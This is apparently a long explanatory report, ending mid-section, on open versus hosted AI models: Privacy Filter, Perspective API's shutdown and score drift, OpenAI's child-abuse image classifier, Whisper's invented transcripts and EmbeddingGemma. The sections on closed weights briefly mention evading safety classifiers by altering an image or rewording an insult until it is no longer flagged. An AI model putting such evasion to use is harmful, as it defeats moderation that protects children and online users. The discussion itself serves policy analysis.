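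Local filtering also helps people who use a closed model. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI pays contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Someone who masks personal data in a document before pasting it into a chatbot depends less on the company's filtering.

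In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) ran Privacy Filter on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. They tested it on synthetic tax forms, payslips, bank statements and similar documents from six locales. The model took about a second per 512 tokens, or less than two seconds per document, so a small office could process 10,000 documents in about five hours.

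But about 25% of the personal details were still in the text afterwards. The documents contained an average of 6.6 details each, so between one and two per document remained. Sadani and Kumar also tried replacing details with realistic fake ones instead of placeholders. This left the same share in the text, because no replacement method can hide a detail that the filter missed.

GPT-4o, a hosted model, can be more accurate than Privacy Filter. It scored 0.702 on SPY's medical text, against Privacy Filter's 0.464, but a clinic would have to send it unmasked consultations. Fine-tuning Privacy Filter on the clinic's own notes could narrow the gap without sending patient data to an outside provider, but someone at the clinic would have to label a few hundred notes.

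Presidio and GLiNER ran locally before OpenAI released Privacy Filter, so Privacy Filter's main contribution is better accuracy on some kinds of text. Smaller models may soon compete on speed. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a Cisco detector with 141 million weights that processed about ten times as many texts per second as Privacy Filter and used a twentieth of the memory. They plan to publish it. The detector also had higher span scores, but the comparison covered only emails and phone numbers and used Cisco's labels, which include organisations' phone numbers that Privacy Filter is designed to ignore.

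### What OpenAI warns against

OpenAI warns users not to treat Privacy Filter as a guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance. Masking is weaker than anonymisation because ordinary facts left in the text can still identify someone. A note about "the mayor's youngest daughter, who had a kidney transplant last spring" contains no name, address or number, but people in town would know who she is.

Masking too much can also do harm, since a doctor or lawyer may need the missing words. The filter seems to mask too much in the sample email in OpenAI's announcement. It masks the date of a product launch as a private date, although OpenAI defines that category as dates that identify a private person. It also masks a project's file number as an account number.

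OpenAI recommends keeping human reviewers for medical, legal, financial, personnel, education and government work. It also advises testing the model on local data before use, because the default settings may not suit that data.

Privacy Filter's categories are also fixed, so an organisation that wants it to follow a different definition of personal data has to fine-tune it. A forum using gpt-oss-safeguard can change that model's behaviour by rewriting a paragraph of its written policy. OpenAI has fine-tuned an internal version of Privacy Filter to distinguish private details, such as a home address, from public ones, such as an official state residence.

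## Perspective API and OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier: safety models kept as hosted services

Users of a hosted classifier depend on the developer to keep it running and to tell them when it changes, whereas a clinic that has downloaded Privacy Filter can keep using the same copy for as long as it likes. Google's Perspective API, which has scored online comments for toxicity since 2017, shuts down on 31 December 2026. Six weeks before the shutdown date, OpenAI launched a hosted classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. Keeping Perspective's weights closed harmed researchers and protected very little, but the argument for keeping the weights of OpenAI's classifier closed is much stronger.

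### How researchers came to rely on Perspective

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built Perspective to help publishers moderate comments. A user sends a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and scores for insults, threats, profanity and similar attributes. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A newspaper might publish comments that score below 0.7 immediately and hold the rest for a moderator.

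Researchers soon began using the scores as data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Eighteen were general critiques, and the other 223 divide as follows.

| What the researchers did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other toxicity detectors | 83 |
| Scored the output of language models | 61 |
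| Studied online discussion | 50 |
| Removed toxic text from training data | 29 |

The service was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document their commercial APIs, and Google's name made it credible. At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Two widely used tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, adopted it, so anyone comparing a new model with published results had to use it too. *Toxic Bias* (2023), which criticises Perspective for rating German text as too toxic, still calls it a foundation for academic research on online abuse.

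A moderator can overrule a score they disagree with, but a researcher who scores a million tweets can't check them all, so any error in the classifier ends up in the published result.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not choose a version, and Jigsaw kept no public log of changes to the model.

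*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) measured the effect using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings. A language model writes 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective scores them. One common measure takes the highest score for each opening and averages these scores across all openings.

The researchers took continuations that GPT-3 had written for the original study and scored them again with Perspective. On toxic openings, GPT-3's score fell from the published 0.75 to 0.62. If a lab had tested its own model at that point and got 0.66, the model would have looked clearly better than GPT-3 based on the published score, but slightly worse when both were scored with the same version of Perspective.

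The openings also have toxicity scores. When the team rescored them, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM, which was only about six months old at the time. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 34th to 23rd place because its older scores had made it look more toxic than models tested later.

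Pozzobon recommends that researchers publish the text their models generate, record the date of scoring, and rescore older text before making comparisons. This advice is sensible, but rescoring will be impossible from January 2027, when the service will no longer be running. If Jigsaw had published each version's weights, researchers could have named the version they used, and anyone could have run it again.

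### What open weights would not have fixed

Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues describe several faults that publishing the weights would have left in place.

Perspective scored each text without information about the speaker or the audience, so it could mistake a reclaimed slur for an attack. It processed only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. Its public definition required a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the people labelling the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

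The scores are easy to misread as well. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would find a comment toxic. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set containing equal amounts of toxic and non-toxic text, which is unlike any real website. On tweets from the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human judgments of political incivility. (Incivility isn't quite what Perspective was built to detect, which is part of the criticism.)

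Perspective's scores were unfair to several groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged African-American English too often, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 while the same insult in English got 0.97.

Developers made such errors harder to notice by using Perspective twice, first to clean a model's training data and then to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, the developer removes text in that dialect, the model learns to write less of it, and Perspective then gives the model a better toxicity score. The same could happen with an open-weight classifier used for both jobs.

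Outsiders would have needed more than the model's weights to find the cause of a bias. They could measure the gaps between groups but could not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or what those people believed. Hartmann and colleagues admit that Perspective's record looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own bias tests. Nobody has comparable evidence about its closed competitors.

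Their main conclusion is that a research field should build and govern its own measuring tools. They set out ten requirements for these tools. The five technical requirements are citable versions, a stated scope, attention to context, scores that reflect disagreement among people, and separate results for each language. The five governance requirements are independence from the companies whose models the tool evaluates, openness to audit, definitions worked out with the affected communities, published corrections, and funding from more than one source.

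According to the paper, no available classifier has both citable versions and a properly stated scope. Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation API is free, has fixed categories, and lets its developer change the model behind an unchanged name, in this case "omni-moderation-latest". Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from the prompt, and researchers don't record prompts carefully enough. This last problem seems much easier to fix than the others. A researcher who publishes the prompt, the threshold and the exact version of the weights gives others nearly everything they need to repeat the measurement.

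### What Google leaves to Perspective's users

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective API is closing because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and because Jigsaw wants to work on new challenges. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher limits in February 2026. It is offering no direct help with migration, though it mentions that Perspective inspired various other tools.

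For comment moderation, the first reason is plausible. In Google's own comparison on ToxicChat, even the smallest ShieldGemma model beat Perspective by a wide margin. But a better classifier doesn't help someone who needs to check a 2021 result obtained with Perspective.

The closest open substitute for Perspective is probably Detoxify, whose developers trained it on datasets that Jigsaw had published for competitions. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) scored tweets with several tools and found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, compared with 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation API. Perspective and Detoxify therefore rank tweets in a broadly similar order, but their scores can differ, so a newspaper that switches to Detoxify has to choose a new threshold. Detoxify covers only seven languages, so the newspaper may need another tool for others. Detoxify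 has probably also picked up many of Perspective's mistakes, because it learned from Jigsaw's labels.

Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of Perspective's scores by releasing those for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. To respect the datasets' terms, they published only the scores and an identifier for each text, so users must get the texts from the original sources, where some posts may no longer be available. The archive lets researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but it can't score new ones.

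The paper also asks Jigsaw to release the model for each language and the instructions given to labellers, where ownership permits. Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta, set a precedent when it moved to the nonprofit consortium MLCommons in 2022. Releasing Perspective would carry little risk. Someone could use the weights to reword an insult until it scored below a website's threshold, but people can already practise on Detoxify, and few websites will rely on Perspective after December.

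### How OpenAI's image classifier works, and who can use it

Images of child sexual abuse, usually called CSAM (child sexual abuse material), require unusual handling because possessing them is a crime in most countries. Online services look for known images with hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of images that experts have already confirmed as abuse. This works well but can't find new images, so services need a classifier for those.

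Some classifiers for new material combine two ordinary models, one that detects nudity and one that estimates age, so a developer can build them without any abuse images. But François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that such a system may miss a picture in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. The alternative is to train directly on confirmed abuse images, which few organisations can lawfully do.

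OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. The classifier scores how likely an image is to show abuse and separately signals whether the material may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that no other widely available classifier offers this second signal.

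Access is free but requires an application. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, the nonprofit that worked on gpt-oss-safeguard, offers a free tool called Coop that does both and now connects to the classifier. A small website can therefore meet the technical conditions without buying software, but it still needs people to look at the images.

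These conditions are normal in this field. OpenAI's guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, lists two other classifiers for new material, one from the nonprofit Thorn and one from Google. François and colleagues counted fewer than five on the market in April 2026, so a third free or commercial option makes a noticeable difference to buyers, even without public weights.

### What 48% fewer flags means

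OpenAI published a model card (OpenAI, 2026) with the classifier. A model card describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it fails. This one reports an offline evaluation, an online evaluation and tests by early partners. The offline evaluation used labelled images held back from training. The online evaluation compared the new classifier with the tool OpenAI was already using, on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT.

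OpenAI estimated that, on those uploads, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, its precision would be 10%. The new classifier would flag 520 images, and about 100 of them would show abuse, so its precision would be about 19%. Reviewers would look at about 420 harmless images instead of 900.

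Precision nearly doubles from any starting point, because dividing it by 0.52 multiplies it by about 1.92. A precision of 1% would rise to 1.9%, and one of 40% to 77%. A platform therefore can't work out from the 48% figure alone what share of its flags will be right.

It also doesn't establish recall, the share of abusive images that the tools caught. If the uploads contained 125 abusive images, neither tool would have caught about 25 of them, but if there were 400, that number would be about 300. To estimate recall, someone would have to check a large sample of the images that neither tool flagged.

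The offline evaluation can't show what precision a platform will get because, as with the text classifiers, precision drops when violations are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test set. OpenAI warns of this difference in its card, and that warning is more useful to a safety team than a single high score.

ChatGPT's traffic may be unlike that of other services too, as AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) points out. The partners' results help a little here. Newsroom America reports three:

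- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

These percentages measure different things. The figure from fal is precision for only the highest-scoring flags, while SafetyKit's is recall for one type of image. The ban rate depends on invideo AI's rules as well as the classifier, since a company might ban someone for a legal image or require more evidence before acting. The results suggest that the classifier is useful outside ChatGPT, but they aren't enough to rank it against Thorn's or Google's.

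### The case for publishing the results

In the card's most troubling result, the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, argues that publishing such figures is itself progress. Other makers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products have the same gap, or a smaller or worse one. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases are likely, given what researchers have found in other moderation tools. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and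 show improvement.

In the meantime, the figures give a safety team reason to change how it uses the classifier. It could lower its threshold so that the classifier catches more images from every group, though this would create more review work. It could also stop treating a low score as proof that an image is harmless and send more user reports directly to a reviewer.

Companies had kept quiet because the first to publish imperfect results invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits, and has no competitor's figures to compare with its own. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers". They had asked for model cards seven months before OpenAI published one. ROOST applies some pressure through Coop, which displays a model card for every outside tool it connects to and leaves the fields empty if the developer has published nothing.

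This praise comes from interested parties. François is ROOST's founding president and a co-author of both articles, and ROOST worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop. The argument still holds, since the racial gap is embarrassing for OpenAI and useful for others to know about. But OpenAI chose and ran the main tests, and outsiders can't repeat them. The access requirements may even exclude some of the people best placed to try, such as academic auditors, who run no platform and have no uploads to report.

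### Possible reasons for keeping these weights closed

ROOST attributes the approval conditions to the sensitivity of the material. That explains why OpenAI checks who uses the classifier, but it doesn't fully explain why an approved organisation has to send images to OpenAI instead of running its own copy. The possible reasons below are inferred from how such classifiers work and from the law; OpenAI has not stated them.

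The most important reason to keep the image classifier hosted is probably to prevent evasion. Someone with the weights could privately alter and retest an image until the classifier no longer flagged it. With a hosted service, OpenAI can refuse that person access and notice suspicious patterns of requests. Giving the weights only to approved organisations might not help for long, because one leaked copy would be enough. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after being shared this way.

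People could also misuse the child-abuse classifier to find abuse images in a large collection, or to help train an image generator to produce them. They could misuse a toxicity classifier in similar ways, but the result would be insults, which people can write without help.

Image models can retain traces of the pictures they were trained on, and it is uncertain how courts would treat public weights derived from illegal images. NCMEC's controls on its data might also prevent OpenAI from publishing a model trained on that data, even if OpenAI wanted to.

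François and colleagues argue that secrecy alone is a poor defence against evasion, since determined people find a classifier's weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should combine several safeguards so that getting past one is not enough. They are responding to the claim, sometimes made by companies, that even a model card would help offenders. Their argument is persuasive for publishing performance figures. Knowing that a classifier is weaker on some kinds of image gives an offender a rough hint, whereas having the weights would let them test the exact image before uploading it. OpenAI could therefore publish the evaluation at much lower risk than the model.

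Publishing the weights would also help less here than it did with text classifiers. Outside researchers could download Llama Guard 4, run it on their own test sets and find that it missed many harmful requests. Few of them could lawfully assemble a test set of abuse images, so most could not test an image classifier this way even with its weights. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC hold a confidential test set, run developers' models against it and return standardised results without sharing the images. This would allow a fair comparison of OpenAI's, Thorn's and Google's classifiers even if none of them published weights.

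Closed weights still have drawbacks. An organisation that OpenAI rejects, or that can't send its users' images to another company, may have to combine openly available nudity and age models, which will miss more abuse images. Approved users also face the problem Pozzobon found with Perspective. If OpenAI retrains the classifier, a threshold chosen from November's model card may no longer give the same results. OpenAI could address this by numbering its versions, announcing changes in advance and publishing new results for each version.

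OpenAI could also lose interest, as Google did. Until now it has had its own reason to maintain a tool like this, because it has to scan what people upload to ChatGPT. But OpenAI has said that it previously relied on Thorn's classifier for part of that work, and it could switch to another supplier again. A public release would protect users if that happened, but would bring all the risks above. It would be safer for NCMEC to hold a copy of the weights and the right to run the service if OpenAI stopped, much as MLCommons took over Dynabench from Meta.

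## Whisper: open speech recognition

OpenAI will switch off its hosted version of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, on 26 February 2027, eight weeks after Google closes Perspective. But OpenAI published Whisper's weights in September 2022, so people can keep using the model indefinitely. Outsiders have built many other models from it, and researchers have used the weights to study its best-known fault, that it sometimes writes sentences nobody said. The last open version seems to be from October 2024, and OpenAI's newer transcription models are all closed.

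### From sound to text

Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the text. The software cuts a recording into 30-second pieces and turns each into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. The original version measures 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, so the picture is 80 squares high and 3,000 wide. The encoder halves the width and produces 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, using these lists and the tokens it has already written.

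A few special tokens at the start control what the decoder does. One gives the language, out of 99, and either the user can set it or the model can predict it. The next selects transcription or translation into English. If a caller says "Le train part à midi", the transcription token yields that sentence and the translation token yields "The train leaves at noon." Another token turns off timestamps, which otherwise mark when each caption begins and ends. OpenAI also trained the model to produce a "no speech" token when nobody is talking.

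OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with an English translation. Many web transcripts come from other speech recognisers, so OpenAI filtered out those with telltale signs, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. The main advantage was the variety of the recordings. Earlier models could match a person on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, but made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. Whisper largely closed that gap without fine-tuning.

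Although Whisper's decoder can write any sentence, it learned only to write text that goes with a recording. It can't follow instructions or write a program on request, so Whisper is much narrower than gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Later versions and what outsiders built

Whisper comes in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI improved the largest model twice. For large-v3, released in November 2023, it used 1 million hours of audio with web transcripts and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed, according to OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*. OpenAI had removed other companies' machine transcripts from the first training set. Most transcripts in the new set came from its own model, yet errors fell by 10 to 20%.

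The October 2024 version, large-v3-turbo, has 4 decoder layers instead of 32. This saves a lot of time because the encoder runs once per 30-second piece of audio, while the decoder runs once per token, perhaps a hundred times. OpenAI also gained from publishing Whisper's weights, because it took the idea of using fewer decoder layers from Distil-Whisper, a smaller model that Sanchit Gandhi and colleagues had trained on Whisper's transcripts. *Whisper large-v3-turbo* (Wu, 2024) quotes the release note acknowledging Distil-Whisper as the source.

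Other outsiders have made Whisper smaller still. OpenASR's *Whisper Large v3 Turbo* includes versions with weights stored at lower precision, shrinking the file from 1.62 gigabytes to 564 megabytes. The smallest transcribed an 11-second clip in under three seconds on an Apple laptop chip. The transcript didn't change, but one clip isn't enough to judge accuracy. Kotoba-Whisper specialises in Japanese, and the developer Mesolitica has published versions for Malay. According to OpenAI's documentation, as little as five hours of labelled speech can be enough for fine-tuning.

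Developers have also used parts of Whisper in larger systems, much as Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder. Mistral's Voxtral joins a fine-tuned Whisper encoder to a general language model. In March 2026, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues found that 32% of the open models in their *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a running comparison of speech recognisers, used Whisper's encoder or its design. That share includes OpenAI's own versions of Whisper.

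The page for OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* showed 7.8 million downloads in one month of mid-2026. The number of users is probably far lower, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. Still, Fortune (2024) reported 4.2 million monthly downloads for a then-recent version of Whisper two years earlier, so use doesn't seem to have collapsed since OpenAI moved on from it.

### Sentences that nobody said

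In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The researchers transcribed each recording in April and again in May 2023, then looked for transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the person had said. They checked these by hand and found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total.

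They judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a garbled passage in which somebody "killed a number of people". It added made-up names, illnesses or web addresses to other transcripts. Several ended with thanks to the audience for watching, wording that probably comes from captions on online videos.

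Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%), and longer pauses made it more likely. OpenAI says the model invents text because it tries to predict the next word while transcribing the audio. During a pause there is little audio to transcribe, so the model can rely more on prediction.

The hosted service had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. But retesting known failures can't uncover new ones, and the researchers found a new one in a random sample of 250. Their 1.4% estimate was probably too low, because the method missed any passage that Whisper invented identically both times.

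Koenecke and colleagues considered this a problem specific to OpenAI, since systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no comparable text on the same 187 recordings. That comparison was biased against Whisper, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. Newer evidence suggests that other developers' models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested recent models from other developers on files containing only noise. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25.2% of them. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers had also assembled the test set.

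These inventions barely affect word error rate, the standard measure of accuracy. It is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "take ten milligrams every day" and the transcript reads "take two milligrams every day", one word in five is wrong, so the rate is 20%. If 1% of recordings each gain ten invented words and the average recording has 14 words, roughly as in the aphasia study, the overall rate rises by only about 0.7 percentage points, which a buyer comparing averages could easily miss.

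A doctor reading a transcript the next day can't spot an invented drug without going back to the recording. The danger is that people rely on transcripts because they are usually right. This risk has little to do with general capability, since Whisper can't help anyone plan an attack or write malware. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in high-risk settings such as decision-making, but it can't enforce that advice on people who run their own copies.

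### What researchers did with the weights

Koenecke and colleagues could see only what the hosted service returned. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internal activity. They often use recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is blank.

The rates on such recordings are high but vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues found large-v3 wrote something for 40.3% of them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same model on their own test set. Neither figure measures how often Whisper invents text in an ordinary conversation, where somebody is usually talking.

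Some ways to reduce Whisper's hallucinations don't require access to its weights. A program can first find the stretches of speech and send only those to Whisper. Brown University's transcription service does this with a third-party tool, WhisperX, and the university reports far fewer hallucinations. A program can also delete phrases that Whisper is known to hallucinate, using a list such as the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), but this may remove phrases that someone actually said, such as "thank you".

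Other remedies work inside the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrained a small part of Whisper and cut invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% without losing accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues left the weights unchanged. They identified patterns in the encoder's internal signals that accompany invented text and pushed the signals away from those patterns as the encoder ran. This lowered the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33% but slightly reduced accuracy. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so only OpenAI could try them on a model it keeps closed.

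Open weights can also spread faults. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper can inherit Whisper's defects because they learned from its transcripts. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

### Closed successors and open rivals

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced gpt-4o-transcribe and a smaller version, both available only through its API. VentureBeat reported that they were meant to replace Whisper. OpenAI's *GPT-4o Transcribe* describes the larger one as powered by GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI keeps closed. Publishing that transcription model might therefore have released much more than a transcription tool, which was never a concern with Whisper. GPT-Transcribe followed in July 2026 and is also available only through the API.

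By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-Transcribe had an error rate of 19.27% on recordings in 22 languages, against 40.37% for the hosted Whisper, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026). On real-world recordings in nine languages, the rates were 8.98% and 15.21%. But the hosted Whisper is large-v2, which dates from 2022. If the 10 to 20% improvement in large-v3 carried over to the second test, large-v3's error rate would be about 12 to 14%.

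The gap is much smaller in an outside comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. In late November 2026, GPT-Transcribe had an error rate of 3.3% there, while large-v3 had 4.1% on the best of three hosting services and 10.1% on the worst. How a company runs large-v3 can therefore affect accuracy far more than the choice between it and OpenAI's successor. The leading closed models had error rates below 2%.

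Several open models now beat Whisper too. The table gives word error rates in percent from Srivastav and colleagues' comparison of March 2026. (The team includes people from NVIDIA, Mistral and OpenAI, but its test scripts are public.)

| Model | Short English recordings | Five other European languages | Long English recordings | Languages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42 | 3.83 | 9.73 | 14 |
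| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | 5.76 | 5.11 | – | 52 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet v3 | 6.32 | 4.81 | 10.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 6.62 | 3.70 | – | 8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44 | 4.81 | 11.2 | 99 |
| Meta Omnilingual 7B v2 | 8.14 | 4.39 | – | 1,676 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (closed) | 5.83 | 2.67 | 7.32 | over 90 |

Cohere's open model ranked first on short English recordings, ahead of every closed model. Parakeet is less accurate but transcribes an hour of audio in about a second, while large-v3 takes 25 seconds on the same processor.

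These rankings change from one comparison to another. Artificial Analysis gives Cohere's model an error rate of 4.6%, slightly worse than Whisper's best result, and gives Voxtral Small, which does well in both comparisons, 2.8%. For an English-language podcast, any of the top few models could reasonably replace Whisper. There are fewer choices for languages outside Cohere's 14, and Whisper may still be one of the better ones.

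### When OpenAI stops updating it

The shutdown of hosted Whisper shows the value of the open copy. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) told developers to stay on hosted Whisper if they needed ready-made subtitle files, because the new models don't produce them. On 26 August, OpenAI announced that it would shut down hosted Whisper six months later. Microsoft is closing its hosted copy sooner, on 15 December 2026, and Digital Matters' *Transcription Model Retirement Dates for Captioning* (2026) warns that caption scripts that still call it will fail.

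Unlike Perspective's users, a university that captions its lectures this way can download the same kind of model and keep its timestamps, or pay another company to run it. Artificial Analysis lists large-v3-turbo at $0.67 per 1,000 minutes from the hosting company Groq, compared with $6.00 for OpenAI's hosted Whisper.

Users won't get maintenance. OpenAI hasn't said that the open series is over, but it hasn't released a new version in two years, and it now also uses the name for a closed, paid model, GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Outsiders can fine-tune Whisper for new vocabulary or another dialect, but they can't rebuild it from scratch with a cleaner training set because OpenAI never published the recordings. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Whisper* page, the sources of those recordings aren't fully documented either.

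The outside fixes for invented text are also spread across separate projects. Someone who downloads Whisper from OpenAI's page gets none of them, and only OpenAI can change that file. A small clinic may never hear of *Calm-Whisper*. It would help if OpenAI tested the best of these fixes and either built one into a final open release or linked to it from the download page. This would cost far less than training a new model.

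## EmbeddingGemma: an open model for search and retrieval

Google publishes a small embedding model, EmbeddingGemma, and sells access to stronger closed ones. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Companies store the vectors of their documents so that people can search the documents. Those vectors are of little use once nobody can run the model that produced them, so a company that loses a hosted embedding model is worse off than OpenAI's customers will be when it switches off hosted Whisper. They will still have their old transcripts, which any program can read.

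### Searching by meaning

Suppose a customer types "How do I get a refund?" into a shop's help page, and the article they need is titled "Returning an item for your money back". The question and the title share no important words, so a keyword search could easily miss the article. An embedding search turns the question into a vector and looks for the documents whose vectors are most similar. Many chatbots also get their facts this way, through software that finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

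The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here are three texts with invented vectors of three numbers each.

| Text | Vector | Length |
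|---|---|---|
| "How do I get a refund?" | (3, 4, 0) | 5 |
| "Returning an item for your money back" | (4, 3, 0) | 5 |
| "Resetting your password" | (2, −1, 2) | 3 |

For the question and the article on returns, the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The question's similarity to the article on passwords is 2/15, or about 0.13, so the search lists the article on returns first. Similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it. EmbeddingGemma's vectors have 768 numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning.

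### The contrastive objective

Google trained the model on queries paired with passages that answer them, as Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) explain in *EmbeddingGemma*. Contrastive training gives a query and its answer similar vectors and pushes wrong answers away. For example $i$ in a batch, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is essentially

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,p_i^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q_i,p_i^+)/\tau}+w_i\,e^{s(q_i,p_i^-)/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}m_{ij}\,e^{s(q_i,p_j^+)/\tau}}$$

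- $q_i$ is the query's vector, $p_i^+$ is the vector of the passage that answers it, and $s$ is cosine similarity.
- $p_i^-$ is the vector of a "hard negative", a passage that looks relevant but doesn't answer the query. Its weight $w_i$ is $e^{5s(q_i,p_i^-)}$, which makes the most tempting wrong answers count most.
- $p_j^+$ is the answer to another query in the batch, which serves as a wrong answer to this one.
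- $m_{ij}$ is normally 1. It is 0 if example $j$ has the same query or answer as example $i$, since that answer wouldn't be wrong.
- $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. Lowering it makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

In a simple example, the temperature is 0.1 and the query has one wrong answer, taken from elsewhere in the batch. If the right answer has a similarity of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, the fraction is about 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.7 and 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.993 and the loss falls to about 0.007.

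Most of these pairs needed no human labelling. In the first, longer stage, Google paired the titles of billions of web pages with their text. It used hard negatives only in a shorter second stage, which had better data. Google also added a loss that spreads the vectors of unrelated texts apart, so that databases can round off the numbers in the vectors and search them faster.

### The September 2025 release

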